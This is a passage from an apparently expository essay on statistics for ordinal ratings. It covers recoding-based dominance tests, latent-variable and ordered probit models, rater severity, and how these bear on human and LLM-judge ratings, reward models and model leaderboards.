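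The four methods disagreed about which gaps were wide, so they can't supply a corrected coding, but they agree better on the size of the departure from equal spacing. The latest revision relies mainly on a new slider experiment from April 2026, which gave a departure of 0.174, and it puts the upper limit of plausible departures between 0.15 and 0.20. About a third of respondents reported equal steps, another third departed from them by well under 0.20, and few exceeded 0.50. Individual departures also looked largely idiosyncratic. If they go in different directions, they partly cancel out in a panel, and the average spacing is more even than a typical rater's.

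People may not know how they use a scale, so the slider results alone would be weak evidence. The height and weight ratings don't depend on self-knowledge, but they are evidence about satisfaction ratings only if people rate their satisfaction the way they rate their bodies. Kaiser and Lepinteur also cite Kaiser and Oswald (2022), who found a nearly straight-line relationship between people's satisfaction with a job, partner or home and their chance of later leaving it. This supports equal spacing only if the chance of leaving rises evenly as true satisfaction falls.

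Two differences make it risky to apply the 0.20 limit to a five-point quality scale. First, these experiments used eleven points, and the same smooth bend in a scale produces a larger measured departure from equal spacing when there are fewer points. For example, squaring the numbers from 1 to 5 gives a departure of 0.22 with five points and 0.13 with eleven points spread over the same range. For such bends, a limit of 0.15 to 0.20 on eleven points corresponds to roughly 0.26 to 0.35 on five. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, likewise conclude from a review of the evidence that departures seem larger on scales with as few as three options.

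Second, the life-satisfaction scale consists mostly of numbers without descriptions, while many quality scales describe each point in words. Someone choosing between "harmful", "useless" and "adequate" may ignore the numbers. Either way, a plausible recoding could reverse B's lead over A or C's lead over B.

### Applying the test

For any two rating distributions, the test runs as follows:

1. Compute the exceedance shares and subtract one answer's from the other's to get the gap weights.
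2. If no two weights have opposite signs, one distribution dominates and recoding can't change the order.
3. Otherwise, compute the smallest reversing cost and write out the coding that produces the tie.
4. Read that coding next to the descriptions on the rating form, and decide whether a sensible user of the scores could hold it or something more extreme.

Whether a coding is defensible matters more than its cost. If a 1 means "harmful", a bottom gap a third wider than the others is easy to defend without an experiment. A coding that almost removes the gap between "useless" and "adequate" would be hard to defend even at a moderate cost.

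When the exceedance shares come from a panel, they are estimates. With twenty raters per answer, C's lead over A at "3 or above" is one rater, 19 against 18. The standard error of that difference is about 0.08, so the true difference could easily be negative. Reducing the standard error to half of the observed difference would take around 220 raters per answer. Even if none of twenty raters gives a 1, the true share of 1s could be as high as 14%. In a small panel, chance may therefore make one answer appear to dominate another, or hide dominance that exists.

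Resampling shows how often the dominance disappears and how much the smallest cost varies. Each of a few thousand rounds draws twenty ratings at random, with replacement, from each answer's observed ratings and repeats the test. Plain resampling never produces a rating that nobody gave an answer, so it will never give C a 1. A simple correction is to add half a rating to the count at each point on the scale before drawing.

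### Signs and ratios in published research

The same decomposition works for regressions, which estimate how ratings change with one factor while holding others constant. Each point above the lowest gets its own regression, in which a yes-or-no variable such as "3 or above" replaces the rating. The coefficient under any coding is the sum of these yes-or-no coefficients, each multiplied by the gap between that point and the one below. If the yes-or-no coefficients all have the same sign, no recoding can reverse the result. Kaiser and Vendrik derived this condition, and for a simple comparison of two groups it is the dominance test.

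Kaiser and Lepinteur applied this test to more than 28,000 coefficients from 73 papers on life satisfaction and happiness in leading economics journals. About 60% of the coefficients change sign under some recoding that keeps the order of the answers, and about 25% do so under a plausible one. An earlier version of the paper set the plausibility limit at 0.15 and found 18% instead of 25%, so the result is somewhat sensitive to the limit.

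The 25% figure overstates the risk to the papers' main findings. About four fifths of the coefficients belong to control variables that the papers do not report, and many of these are too close to zero for their sign to mean much. Among coefficients that were statistically significant at the 5% level, Kaiser and Lepinteur call the risk of a reversal under plausible spacing negligible. Results from natural experiments, where something outside people's control changed their circumstances, also reversed less often than other results with similar statistical strength.

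Results on life satisfaction are not unusually easy to reverse by recoding. In the five leading economics journals, some recoding could reverse 41% of the signs for life satisfaction and happiness. In 16 further papers from the same journals, the share was 56% for attitudes to risk, 58% for trust and 44% for political preferences.

Changing the spacing can remove a result's statistical significance more easily than it can reverse its sign. Of the main results that were significant at the 5% level, 15% lose significance under some plausible spacing and 24% under any spacing at all. Nearly all of the vulnerable results are close to the threshold. About 85% of results with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose significance under plausible spacing, while 95% of those with p-values below 0.001 remain significant at the 5% level under every spacing. Plausible spacings can also make 30% of the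 insignificant results significant, so a researcher who tries several and reports the best one could easily produce a false finding. Researchers who don't want to use the standard numbers should choose an alternative before looking at the results.

The relative sizes of effects are the least stable. In a Gallup survey in the United States, with 1.2 million responses, people rated their lives from 0 to 10. Unemployment lowers the rating and income raises it under every possible coding. With equal gaps, the unemployment coefficient is 1.65 times the size of the coefficient on the logarithm of income. At the median household income of \$54,000, a person would therefore need about \$226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. Codings that depart from equal gaps by up to 0.20 give amounts from \$186,000 to \$312,000.

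The sign of an effect is stable as long as the gap-weighted sum stays on one side of zero, so the gaps can change a lot without reversing a strong effect. A ratio of two effects divides one weighted sum by another, so any change in the gaps alters it unless the two sets of weights are proportional, which Kaiser and Lepinteur never found in practice.

In our three-answer example, when the gaps between ratings are equal, C leads B by 0.25 and B leads A by 0.10, a ratio of 2.5. If the bottom gap is 1.2 instead of 1, the ranking stays the same, but the leads become 0.31 and 0.04, a ratio of almost 8. The same problem can affect mean scores used as training rewards.

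### When people who give the same rating differ

The dominance test assumes that a rating has the same value whichever answer it is for. In *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019), Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang drop this assumption. If their argument is correct, it undermines even C's lead over A. They treat happiness as a *latent variable*, one that nobody observes directly. People report it in ordered categories, moving from one category to the next when their happiness crosses a *threshold*. Even if everyone has the same thresholds, each category covers a range of happiness, so people in one group may be happier than people in another who chose the same category.

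Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's rounding problem, described earlier, is an example of this. If raters round up, and their judgments of A are all near the top of the range for each rating while their judgments of C are all near the bottom, the average judgments are about 3.1 for A and 2.45 for C. A is the better answer on average, although C's ratings dominate. Rounding limits the error to one point, but if the ranges can have any width, and the lowest and highest have no outer limit, the error can be any size.

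Very few distributions rule this out. With only two possible answers, everyone in one group would have to say "happy" and everyone in the other "unhappy". With three, the happier group must have nobody in the lowest category, the other group must have nobody in the highest, and the happier group's share in the highest must be at least as large as the other's share in the middle. Bond and Lang (2018) checked nine well-known findings about happiness in their online appendix, and none met the condition. C and A don't meet the five-point version either, which requires, among other things, that C's share of ratings at 4 or above (0.40) be at least as large as A's share at 3 or above (0.90).

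Researchers usually handle this problem by assuming a shape for the latent distribution. Ordered probit, the standard model, assumes a bell curve. But Bond and Lang show that this assumption settles which of two groups has the higher average only if their curves have exactly the same spread. Otherwise the cumulative distributions cross, and stretching the scale on one side of the crossing can reverse the order of the averages without changing anybody's answer.

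A simple way to stretch the scale is to replace each happiness level $h$ by $e^{ch}$, which widens differences at the top. If happiness follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the new average is

$$\exp\!\left(c\mu+\tfrac12c^2\sigma^2\right).$$

As $c$ grows, the $\sigma^2$ term dominates, so the group with the larger spread eventually has the higher average. If that group already had the higher average, replacing $h$ with $-e^{-ch}$ reverses the order instead, because it widens differences at the bottom of the scale.

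In a working paper with the same title, Bond and Lang (2014) tried this on Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered families in poor areas a housing voucher to use in low-poverty areas. If happiness follows a bell curve in each group, the families who received the offer were happier on average than the control group (0.60 against 0.44), but their happiness was less spread out (0.63 against 0.79). A stretch with $c=1.33$ makes the averages equal, and a larger $c$ puts the control group ahead. Bond and Lang suggest that moving may have made both extreme unhappiness and extreme happiness less common.

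Some of their other reversals are harder to believe. Under the usual assumptions, American women's happiness fell relative to men's between the 1970s and the early 2000s. Reversing this trend requires a distribution in which all happy people lie between −0.02 and 0, while 5% of the population is below −250. Bond and Lang admit that this is fairly skewed but correctly reply that it fits the data just as well, so the survey answers alone can't settle the question. Still, people who use such surveys know other things about happiness, and they can reasonably reject a scale on which nearly all the variation is among the most miserable.

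In the appendix, Bond and Lang also test whether different groups use the same thresholds, in the surveys with enough answer options to allow it. They reject the hypothesis of shared thresholds every time. The test assumes a bell curve or a stretched version of one, so a rejection may mean that the assumed shape is wrong rather than that the thresholds differ.

### Using response times

A survey answer doesn't show where a person falls within a category, but the time they take to answer might. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, rely on the finding that people decide faster when they are further from the point of indecision. Someone who is very happy says "happy" at once, while someone only just happy hesitates.

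With two possible answers, this gives a practical test. People who say "happy" within, for example, two seconds are at least a certain distance above the threshold. If, at every time limit, group A has a larger share of people who have said "happy" and a smaller share who have said "unhappy" than group B, then A is happier under any scale. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. In its simplest form, it assumes that distance and speed are related in the same way for everyone, but Liu and Netzer show that it can tolerate a good deal of random variation.

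Liu and Netzer tested the idea in an online survey of about 8,000 people. After each question, a follow-up asked for a more precise answer, such as whether someone who had chosen "rather happy" was very or moderately happy. In all 28 comparisons, people who chose the more extreme option in the follow-up had answered the first question faster on average, and 25 of the differences were significant at the 1% level. With two answer options, Liu and Netzer could then rank groups confidently on attitudes to risk and on satisfaction with work and social life. They could rank only some pairs of groups on overall happiness, and often couldn't rank groups on patience.

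The method failed completely with three options. A person in the middle category who moves away from one threshold gets closer to the other, so a fast answer doesn't reveal which side they are on. A five-point scale has three categories with a threshold on each side. Liu and Netzer conclude that two options with response times may be better than a longer scale without them. This is worth considering for a new study but doesn't help with existing ratings.

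### Limiting differences within a rating

Another reply is that people with the same rating can differ, but the differences are probably not large and systematic enough to matter. Kaiser and Vendrik argue that when no relabelling of the ratings can reverse a result, it is highly speculative to suppose that unobserved differences within categories alone would reverse it.

Their example is income and happiness in the United States from 1973 to 2006. As average income rose, the share of "very happy" people fell, but so did the share of "not too happy" people, by about half as much. If the gaps between categories are equal, average happiness fell slightly. It rose if the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy". No relabelling makes the rise statistically significant, even if the upper gap is zero. Bond and Lang did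 find a significant rise, mainly because their method lets happiness change with income within each category.

Kaiser and Lepinteur looked for such differences directly. They asked people for a rating and then for their exact position within it, and ran the same regressions on both measures. The results were nearly identical. An earlier version of their paper adds three other datasets, and only two of the 42 coefficients in total clearly changed sign. This check assumes that the positions people report within a rating are accurate, so it would miss differences that people can't express on a finer scale.

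Comparing ratings of text often requires only a limited version of the equal-spacing assumption. Suppose the average judgments behind adjacent ratings of A are one unit apart, and that people who give C a particular rating think at most $d$ units less of it, on average, than people who give A that rating. C's lead over A is then at least $0.35-d$, so C stays ahead if $d$ is less than 0.35. The same kind of difference between B and A could erase B's lead at about 0.1 units, even if A's ratings are equally spaced. A researcher can estimate $d$ by having some raters also use a finer scale.

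### The case for approximately equal spacing

*A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales* (Plant, 2024) rejects the choice between treating ratings as purely ordinal and treating them as exact measurements. A slightly distorted scale is still good enough for most purposes, so the useful question is whether people's scales are distorted enough to change a conclusion. Only systematic errors matter much, because random ones cancel out in a large sample.

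Plant's main argument is that people rating their happiness from 0 to 10 want to be understood, but they and their listeners can't ask each other how they read the scale. The sensible choice is therefore the reading both would expect, which is equal steps. A person could treat the scale like the Richter scale, where each step means a tenfold increase, but would have no reason to expect anyone to notice. Plant grants that this shows only what a rational respondent would do, and turns to the evidence for what people actually do. From that evidence, Plant concludes that large departures from equal steps are unlikely but small ones can't be ruled out. At worst, correcting for them would reverse the finding that men are happier than women and slightly alter the ranking of countries.

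Plant disagrees with Bond and Lang partly about happiness itself. Plant assumes that feelings come in amounts, while Bond and Lang regard happiness as purely ordinal. Height has a natural unit, but in their view measuring happiness is like measuring height when people can't agree whether to use centimetres or the logarithm of centimetres. If they are right, no experiment on how people use scales could show that the steps are equal, because there would be no true distances to compare them with. The quality of a chatbot's answer is a harder case than height or happiness, since it combines accuracy, usefulness and harm, and people may weigh these differently. Unless the users of a score agree on what they want from an answer, they will have no common unit in which the steps could be equal.

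The argument from communication is also stronger for bare numbers than for labelled ratings. A rater who marks an answer "harmful" has communicated successfully without thinking about the distance between "harmful" and "useless".

Even if Plant is right about rating scales in general, B's lead over A remains in doubt. A departure from equal spacing with a cost of 0.047 can reverse it, and that is less than half the smallest cost estimated from Kaiser and Lepinteur's experiments.

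## Estimating the distances from rating data

When the recoding test doesn't settle a comparison, as with A and B, another approach is to estimate the gaps from the ratings. The usual tool is the ordered probit model, which assumes that the judgments behind the ratings follow a bell curve.

### From shares to thresholds

The model describes a rating in three steps:

1. A rater forms a judgment of the answer, which can fall anywhere on a continuous line. This judgment is the latent variable.
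2. Judgments of the same answer vary around their average in a bell curve.
3. Four thresholds cut the line into five ranges, and the rater reports the number of the range that contains the judgment.

Write $\tau_1$ to $\tau_4$ for the thresholds, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the judgments, and $\Phi(x)$ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The probability of a rating is the share of judgments below its upper threshold minus the share below its lower one:

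$$P(k)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1}-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

The second term is 0 for rating 1, which has no lower threshold, and the first term is 1 for rating 5, which has no upper threshold. The line has no natural zero or unit, so we can set the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 for one group and measure everything else on that scale.

Suppose a team pools the ratings of many chatbot answers and finds that the five ratings, from lowest to highest, have shares of 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.15. The lowest threshold must have 5% of the bell curve below it, which puts it at −1.64. The second must have 20% below it, and so on.

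| Rating | Share | Running total | Upper threshold | Average judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.64 | −2.06 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.84 | −1.18 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 1.00 | none | 1.55 |

The thresholds are 0.80, 0.84 and 1.04 apart, which are the widths of the ranges for ratings 2, 3 and 4. The ranges for ratings 1 and 5 have no outer limit, so we need a typical judgment for each rating to measure the distances between neighbouring ratings. The last column gives the average judgment within each range, which is the height of the bell curve at the lower threshold minus its height at the upper one, divided by that rating's share of the responses. The four gaps between neighbouring ratings are then 0.88, 0.78, 0.87 and 1.08.

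These gaps depart from equal spacing by 0.07 on Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, well within the range Kaiser and Lepinteur consider plausible. If we rescale the gaps to average 1 and use them to code the ratings, B's lead over A rises from 0.10 to 0.21 and C's lead over B falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

Real scales can look much less evenly spaced. *Ordinal Models*, a set of lecture slides, does the same calculation for 1,160 festivalgoers who rated their mood from 1 to 6. More than half chose 5. The range for 5 is 1.60 wide, while the ranges for 2 and 3 are each about 0.40 wide. But the lowest threshold is very uncertain because only five people chose 1.

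### Separating answers from raters

Pooling treats all answers and raters alike. To tell them apart, we can give each answer $i$ a quality $q_i$ and each rater $j$ a severity $s_j$, and let the average judgment be the difference between them:

$$P(\text{rating}\le k)=\Phi\big(\tau_k-(q_i-s_j)\big).$$

With a strict rater, an answer must be better to reach the same threshold. Software estimates the thresholds, answer qualities and rater severities together by finding the values that make the observed ratings most probable. It usually also assumes that severities follow their own bell curve, which keeps the estimates for raters with few ratings from becoming extreme.

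Suppose the thresholds are those in the table and answer Y is better than answer X by 0.5. A lenient rater has a severity of −1 and a strict one has a severity of 0.5. Their average ratings would be:

| | Lenient rater | Strict rater |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4.29 | 2.88 |
| Y | 4.60 | 3.40 |

If the lenient rater scores only X and the strict rater scores only Y, X wins by 4.29 to 3.40, although Y is better. Averaging over more raters of the same two kinds won't help if the lenient ones still score only X and the strict ones only Y. If both raters score both answers, each gives Y the higher score.

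The table also shows why subtracting each rater's average only partly solves the problem. It removes the overall difference in severity, but Y still leads X by 0.52 points with the strict rater and 0.31 with the lenient one. The lenient rater already gives X mostly 4s and 5s, which leaves little room to rate Y higher. Taylor and Sereno (2023) warn of similar distortions when researchers describe test items by the means and standard deviations of people's ratings.

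Raters can differ in more than severity. Someone who avoids 1 and 5 has outer thresholds far from the centre, and shifting all their thresholds by the same amount can't match those of a rater who uses the whole scale. The model can give each rater separate thresholds, but estimating them requires many ratings per rater. Estimating severity alone still requires different raters to score some of the same answers. If each rater scores a single answer that nobody else scores, there is no way to tell from the data whether a low rating came from a poor answer or a strict rater.

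### Errors from unequal spreads

Researchers usually analyse ratings as ordinary numbers instead of estimating the distances between them. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles that mentioned "Likert" in three leading psychology journals. Every article that analysed ordinal data (68, according to *Ordinal Models*) used a method that treats ratings as equally spaced measurements.

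Liddell and Kruschke show that this can produce three kinds of error. A test may find a difference where the latent means are equal (a false alarm), fail to find a real difference (a miss), or put two groups in the wrong order (an inversion). A graph in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* shows how all three follow from the way the mean rating depends on both the latent mean and the latent spread. We can reproduce them with thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5:

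| Group | Latent mean | Latent standard deviation | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 1 | 3.93 |
| Q | 4 | 3 | 3.49 |
| R | 4.5 | 3 | 3.72 |
| S | 5 | 3 | 3.93 |

P and Q have the same latent mean, but their mean ratings differ by 0.44. P and S have the same mean rating, although S's latent mean is one point higher. R has a higher latent mean than P but a lower mean rating.

The mean falls because the scale stops at 1 and 5. These thresholds are equally spaced, so unequal steps are not the cause. In group Q, many judgments lie far above 4.5, but the raters can only report a 5. Fewer lie below 1.5, so the limit at the top lowers the mean more than the limit at the bottom raises it.

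Inversions between two groups require unequal spreads or different thresholds. If the groups share both, the one with the higher latent mean has a larger share of ratings above every threshold. Its ratings therefore dominate the other group's, and its mean rating is higher under any coding. If the latent means are also equal, the rating distributions are identical and false alarms don't exceed the usual error rate. Unequal spreads alone are not enough. If the latent mean were 3, in the middle of these thresholds, the cuts at the two ends would balance and the mean rating would be 3 whatever the spread. The distortion grows as ratings pile up at one end.

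Two other errors can occur even when spreads are equal. When ratings pile up at one end of the scale, real differences look smaller, so a test is more likely to miss them. The pile-up can also create a false *interaction*, where an effect seems to differ between conditions but doesn't. In the earlier example, the improvement from X to Y is the same for both raters but looks much larger with the strict one.

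Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several items does not reduce these errors, although Carifio and Perla argued that a scale made of many items can have equal intervals even if its items don't. A forum post, *Using brm to reproduce analysis of Liddell and Kruschke (2018)*, describes one of their examples, in which two groups answered three items with equal latent means but different spreads. Each item has the same distortion, and averaging preserves it, so a standard analysis of the averages found a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. The ordered probit analysis correctly found none.

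### The film ratings

Liddell and Kruschke's main real example is a set of star ratings for 36 films on Amazon. Kruschke (2021) analyses two of them in detail:

| Film | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 | 63 | 52 | 89 | 209 | 3.43 |
| Second | 71 | 43 | 92 | 147 | 190 | 3.63 |

A t test shows a significant difference in favour of the second film, but under the ordered probit model the estimated latent means are nearly the same and opinions of the first film are much more spread out.

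A film's latent mean and standard deviation can be roughly calculated from its shares of 1s and 5s. Kruschke fixes the lowest threshold at 1.5 and the highest at 4.5, so that latent values roughly match the star numbers. For the first film, 21% of ratings are 1s, so the lowest threshold is 0.81 standard deviations below the latent mean. Since 60% of ratings are below 5, the highest threshold is 0.25 standard deviations above the mean. The 3 points between the thresholds therefore equal 1.06 standard deviations, which gives a standard deviation of 2.8 and a latent mean of 3.78. The same calculation for the second film gives a standard deviation of 2.0 and a latent mean of 3.73.

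The recoding test leads to a different conclusion. The second film has larger shares of ratings at 2 or above, 3 or above and 4 or above, and the first has a larger share only of 5s. If the three lower gaps are equal, the first film scores higher than the second only when the gap between 4 and 5 is more than five times as wide as each of them. The smallest departure from equal spacing that produces a tie is 0.46, far more than Kaiser and Lepinteur consider plausible.

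The two methods disagree because the recoding test gives a 5 the same value for both films, while the ordered probit model doesn't. By the rough calculation, the average judgment behind a 5 is 6.5 for the first film and 5.8 for the second. Those values come from assuming that a bell curve continues above the top threshold, not from observation. Kruschke points out that the model implies more people had extremely favourable opinions of the first film, which the top of the scale hides, and that a scale with more high options should reveal them. That would be a good test. Without it, the claim that the films are equally good depends heavily on the bell curve. Kruschke claims only that the model is better than treating the stars as measurements that follow a bell curve, not that it is correct.

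Some pairs of films switch order depending on the method. In an example from *Ordinal Models*, a t test puts one film 0.14 standard deviations ahead of another, while an ordered probit model with a separate spread for each film puts it 0.20 behind. Both differences are statistically significant. The slides note that this pair is cherry-picked and that nobody knows how often such disagreements happen.

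*Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018), a blog post about 30 of the films, compares the ordered probit model with an otherwise matching model that fits bell curves directly to the star ratings. The two models rank the films quite differently, and the ordered probit model fits the ratings much better. This shows that a bell curve describes star ratings badly. It doesn't show that the latent mean is a better measure of a film than the mean rating, which is still the best forecast under squared error whatever the shape of the distribution.

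### Detecting small differences

A loss of statistical power is a less striking error than an inversion, but it may be more common in evaluations of generated text, where a new system is often only slightly better than an old one. In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) measured this loss by simulation.

They first fitted ordered probit models to six sets of human ratings of generated text, such as summaries and restaurant descriptions. This gave them realistic thresholds and realistic variation between raters and between texts. They then simulated experiments comparing two systems, with 50, 100 or 500 texts per system and 3 or 10 raters per text. The true difference between the systems ranged from a quarter of the average distance between thresholds to the full distance. They ran 100 experiments for each combination of settings and analysed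 the results with both an ordered probit model and a linear model, each of which allowed for differences between raters and between texts.

In every setting, the ordered probit model was more likely than the linear model to find the difference, especially when the difference was small and the ratings varied a lot. With 50 texts, it had about as much power as the linear model with 100. In the real datasets, 9 of the 12 estimated differences between systems were less than three quarters of the distance between thresholds. To detect a difference of that size 80% of the time with 100 texts and three ratings each, researchers would need the ordered probit model unless the ratings varied unusually little.

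Howcroft and Rieser generated the simulated ratings from an ordered probit model, which gives that model an advantage it might not have with real raters. Power figures also don't measure how often a method reports a difference when there is none. The result is still good evidence that a linear analysis can waste ratings when raters have thresholds, and the remedy requires only computing time. Howcroft and Rieser also recommend clearer instructions. When new raters scored one of the datasets with more detailed guidance, they agreed more.

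### Recent uses

Ordered probit is a type of cumulative link model. Replacing its bell curve with the logistic curve, which is similar but has slightly heavier tails, gives another type, *ordered logit*. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) argued for using these models in human–computer interaction, where researchers often ask people to rate software. They reviewed 94 papers from the field's main conference in 2024 and counted 28 regression-type models, 257 tests across several conditions and 309 pairwise comparisons of ordinal data. Only ten of these 594 analyses used a cumulative link model.

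Many of the researchers tried to avoid the equal-spacing assumption but used methods that bring it back. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, used 61 times, starts by subtracting one of each person's ratings from the other, so a change from 1 to 2 counts the same as a change from 4 to 5, even though the test is reputed to need only the order of the ratings. The aligned rank transform, used 60 times, subtracts averages of the raw ratings before it ranks anything. Syiem and Velloso conclude that the field has no settled method and give worked examples of cumulative link models in the statistical language R.

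LLM judges have thresholds too. Another paper from February 2026, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrows a model from educational testing. *Item response theory* explains test results by the ability of the student and the properties of each question. Here the answer being judged takes the place of the student, and differently worded versions of the judge's prompt take the place of the questions. For answer $j$ and prompt version $p$,

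$$P(\text{rating}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-a_p(\theta_j-b_{pk})\big)} .$$

The quality $\theta_j$ is the same for all versions of the prompt, but each version has its own thresholds $b_{pk}$ and slope $a_p$. The slope measures how sharply the ratings respond to quality. The versions differ only in typing errors, line breaks or synonyms, so a reliable judge should treat them alike.

Choi and colleagues applied the model to seven LLM judges on text and image tasks. They conclude that it can help find the cause of unreliable ratings. If the spread of quality within each rating changes a lot between prompt versions, the judge is too sensitive to wording. If the quality estimates are very uncertain under all versions, the judge itself is too noisy. Only judges that pass both checks are then compared with human raters. This comparison is necessary because a judge that favours long answers under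 every wording would look consistent.

Choi and colleagues also point out that a judge that only ever gives 3, 4 or 5 provides no information about the lower thresholds, so its thresholds aren't comparable with those of a judge that uses the whole scale. They therefore compare judges by the estimated qualities instead.

Reward models, which learn to score answers for use in training other models, can also learn thresholds. They usually learn from people who compare two answers and often rate how much better one is, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". Developers have tended to choose the numbers for these labels by hand. For its 2023 language model Llama 2, Meta tried requiring the better answer's score to lead by an extra 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, depending on which of four labels people chose, which again assumes that the labels are equally spaced.

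*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) proposed learning the thresholds along with the rewards. Its model is an ordered logit in which the latent variable is the difference between the two answers' rewards. The model predicts a stronger label when the difference crosses more thresholds. Training requires a limit on the size of the rewards and thresholds. If the rewards already put every training example in the right range, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same factor greater than 1 makes the model more confident without changing any prediction, so the loss can keep falling indefinitely.

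The method performed as well as or better than methods with hand-picked numbers across benchmarks for chat, reasoning and safety. On new comparisons, about 85% of its predictions were within one level of the human label. That measure is lenient, since a prediction in the middle of the scale counts as correct for three levels. The more useful advance is that people's labels for the pairs determine what the size of a reward difference means.

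The last of these uses combines thresholds with severity. In a workshop paper from August 2026 about leaderboards that rank language models, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, use a *many-facet Rasch model*. It works with the odds of each rating against the one just below it:

$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)}=\theta_n-\delta_p-\alpha_r-\tau_k ,$$

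where $\theta_n$ is the ability of language model $n$, $\delta_p$ the difficulty of prompt $p$, $\alpha_r$ the severity of judge $r$ and $\tau_k$ the threshold for moving up to rating $k$. The thresholds don't have to be equally spaced. With this model, a language model can't rise in the ranking just because a lenient judge scored it.

Katoch and colleagues combine this with a model of pairwise comparisons, which also allows for judges that favour longer answers, answers in a certain position or answers from their own developer's models. They fitted both to MT-Bench. The corrected ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.80 with the uncorrected one, so about one pair of models in ten changed order. MT-Bench has no true ranking to compare with, so it can't show whether these changes made the ranking more accurate. In simulations with 30 language models and a known ranking, the combined model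 usually needed fewer comparisons than simple averages or win rates to get close to the true ranking. The published estimates concern position, length and favouritism, so they don't show how much of the change in the MT-Bench ranking comes from unequal thresholds.

### The shape of the latent distribution

All of these models replace the assumption of equal gaps with an assumption about the shape of the latent distribution. With pooled ratings alone, the data can't test that shape. Five shares contain only four free numbers, and the model has four thresholds, so it reproduces the shares exactly whatever curve we choose. These are the widths of the three middle ranges for the pooled shares used earlier, rescaled to average 1:

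| Assumed curve | Rating 2 | Rating 3 | Rating 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.16 |
| Logistic | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| Long tail of low judgments | 1.22 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Long tail of high judgments | 0.64 | 0.87 | 1.49 |

The two skewed curves are the standard Gumbel curve and its mirror image. The range for rating 4 is the widest of the three under the bell curve, but the narrowest under the skewed curve with a long tail of low judgments.

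The same thing happens with real ratings. *Bayesian mixed effects (aka multi-level) ordinal regression models with brms*, a software tutorial, fits three of these curves to one dataset and gets a log-likelihood (a measure of fit) of −306.36 each time. When it then forces the thresholds to be equally spaced, the log-likelihood falls by 3.8 with the bell curve, 1.3 with the logistic curve and 0.6 with a skewed curve. The evidence against equal spacing is therefore much stronger with the bell curve than with the skewed one.

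The choice can also decide a ranking. Keep the thresholds from the pooled shares, and find the latent mean and spread that best fit each of our three answers:

| Answer | Mean rating | Latent mean, bell curve | Latent mean, long tail of low judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.10 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| B | 3.20 | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| C | 3.45 | 0.0 | −0.5 |

The last two columns have different zeros and units, so only the order within each column matters. B ranks first under the bell curve, narrowly ahead of C, but last under the skewed curve. B's judgments are the most spread out, with a standard deviation of 3.4 under the bell curve against 0.4 for A and 0.65 for C, so B's latent mean depends most on the tails. With twenty raters per answer, the ratings would be only about twice as probable under the bell curve as under the skewed curve, which is far too little evidence to choose between them.

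Larger datasets allow a partial check of the bell curve. If many answers share the same thresholds, the model fits each answer's four free shares with only two numbers specific to that answer, a mean and a spread. The differences between predicted and actual shares then show how well the curve fits. For B, the bell curve predicts 10% of ratings at 3, but the actual share is 20%. With twenty raters, that difference could be due to chance, but if forty raters gave the same shares, a standard test would reject the model at the 5% level.

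The software that *Ordinal Models* uses fits the same spread to all groups unless the user adds a term for it. With that default, the model can't represent the unequal spreads behind Liddell and Kruschke's inversions.

Ratings can't test every assumption, however many are collected, because a latent scale stretched in Bond and Lang's way fits them equally well. They also don't show how far judgments extend beyond the outer thresholds. An analyst can at least fit two or three differently shaped curves and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, as with B, the next step is to collect different data, such as ratings from the same people on a scale with more options at the ends.

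## Summaries and scoring rules that need fewer assumptions

Fitting thresholds did not settle B's rank, because B came first under one latent curve and last under another. Another option is to leave the ratings as they are and report a summary other than the mean. The table shows several summaries of the ratings for the three answers.

| Summary | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.10 | 3.20 | 3.45 | C, B, A |
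| Median | 3 | 3 | 3 | All tied |
| 25th percentile | 3 | 1 | 3 | A and C tied, then B |
| Share rated 4 or above | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.40 | B, C, A |
| Mean of stated values (−10, 0, 2, 3, 4) | 2.00 | −0.85 | 2.40 | C, A, B |
| Chance of outrating a rating from the pool | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.55 | C, B, A |

None of the summaries ranks A above C, because C dominates A. B ranks first, second or last depending on what the summary measures.

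### The median and other percentiles

The median survives any recoding that keeps the ratings in order, and the losses that lead to it show why. Absolute error is one of them, and Gneiting gives the general form. For the percentile at level $\alpha$, which is 0.5 for the median, the loss for reporting $c$ when the rating is $k$ is

$$S(c,k)=\big(\mathbf 1\{c\ge k\}-\alpha\big)\big(g(c)-g(k)\big),$$

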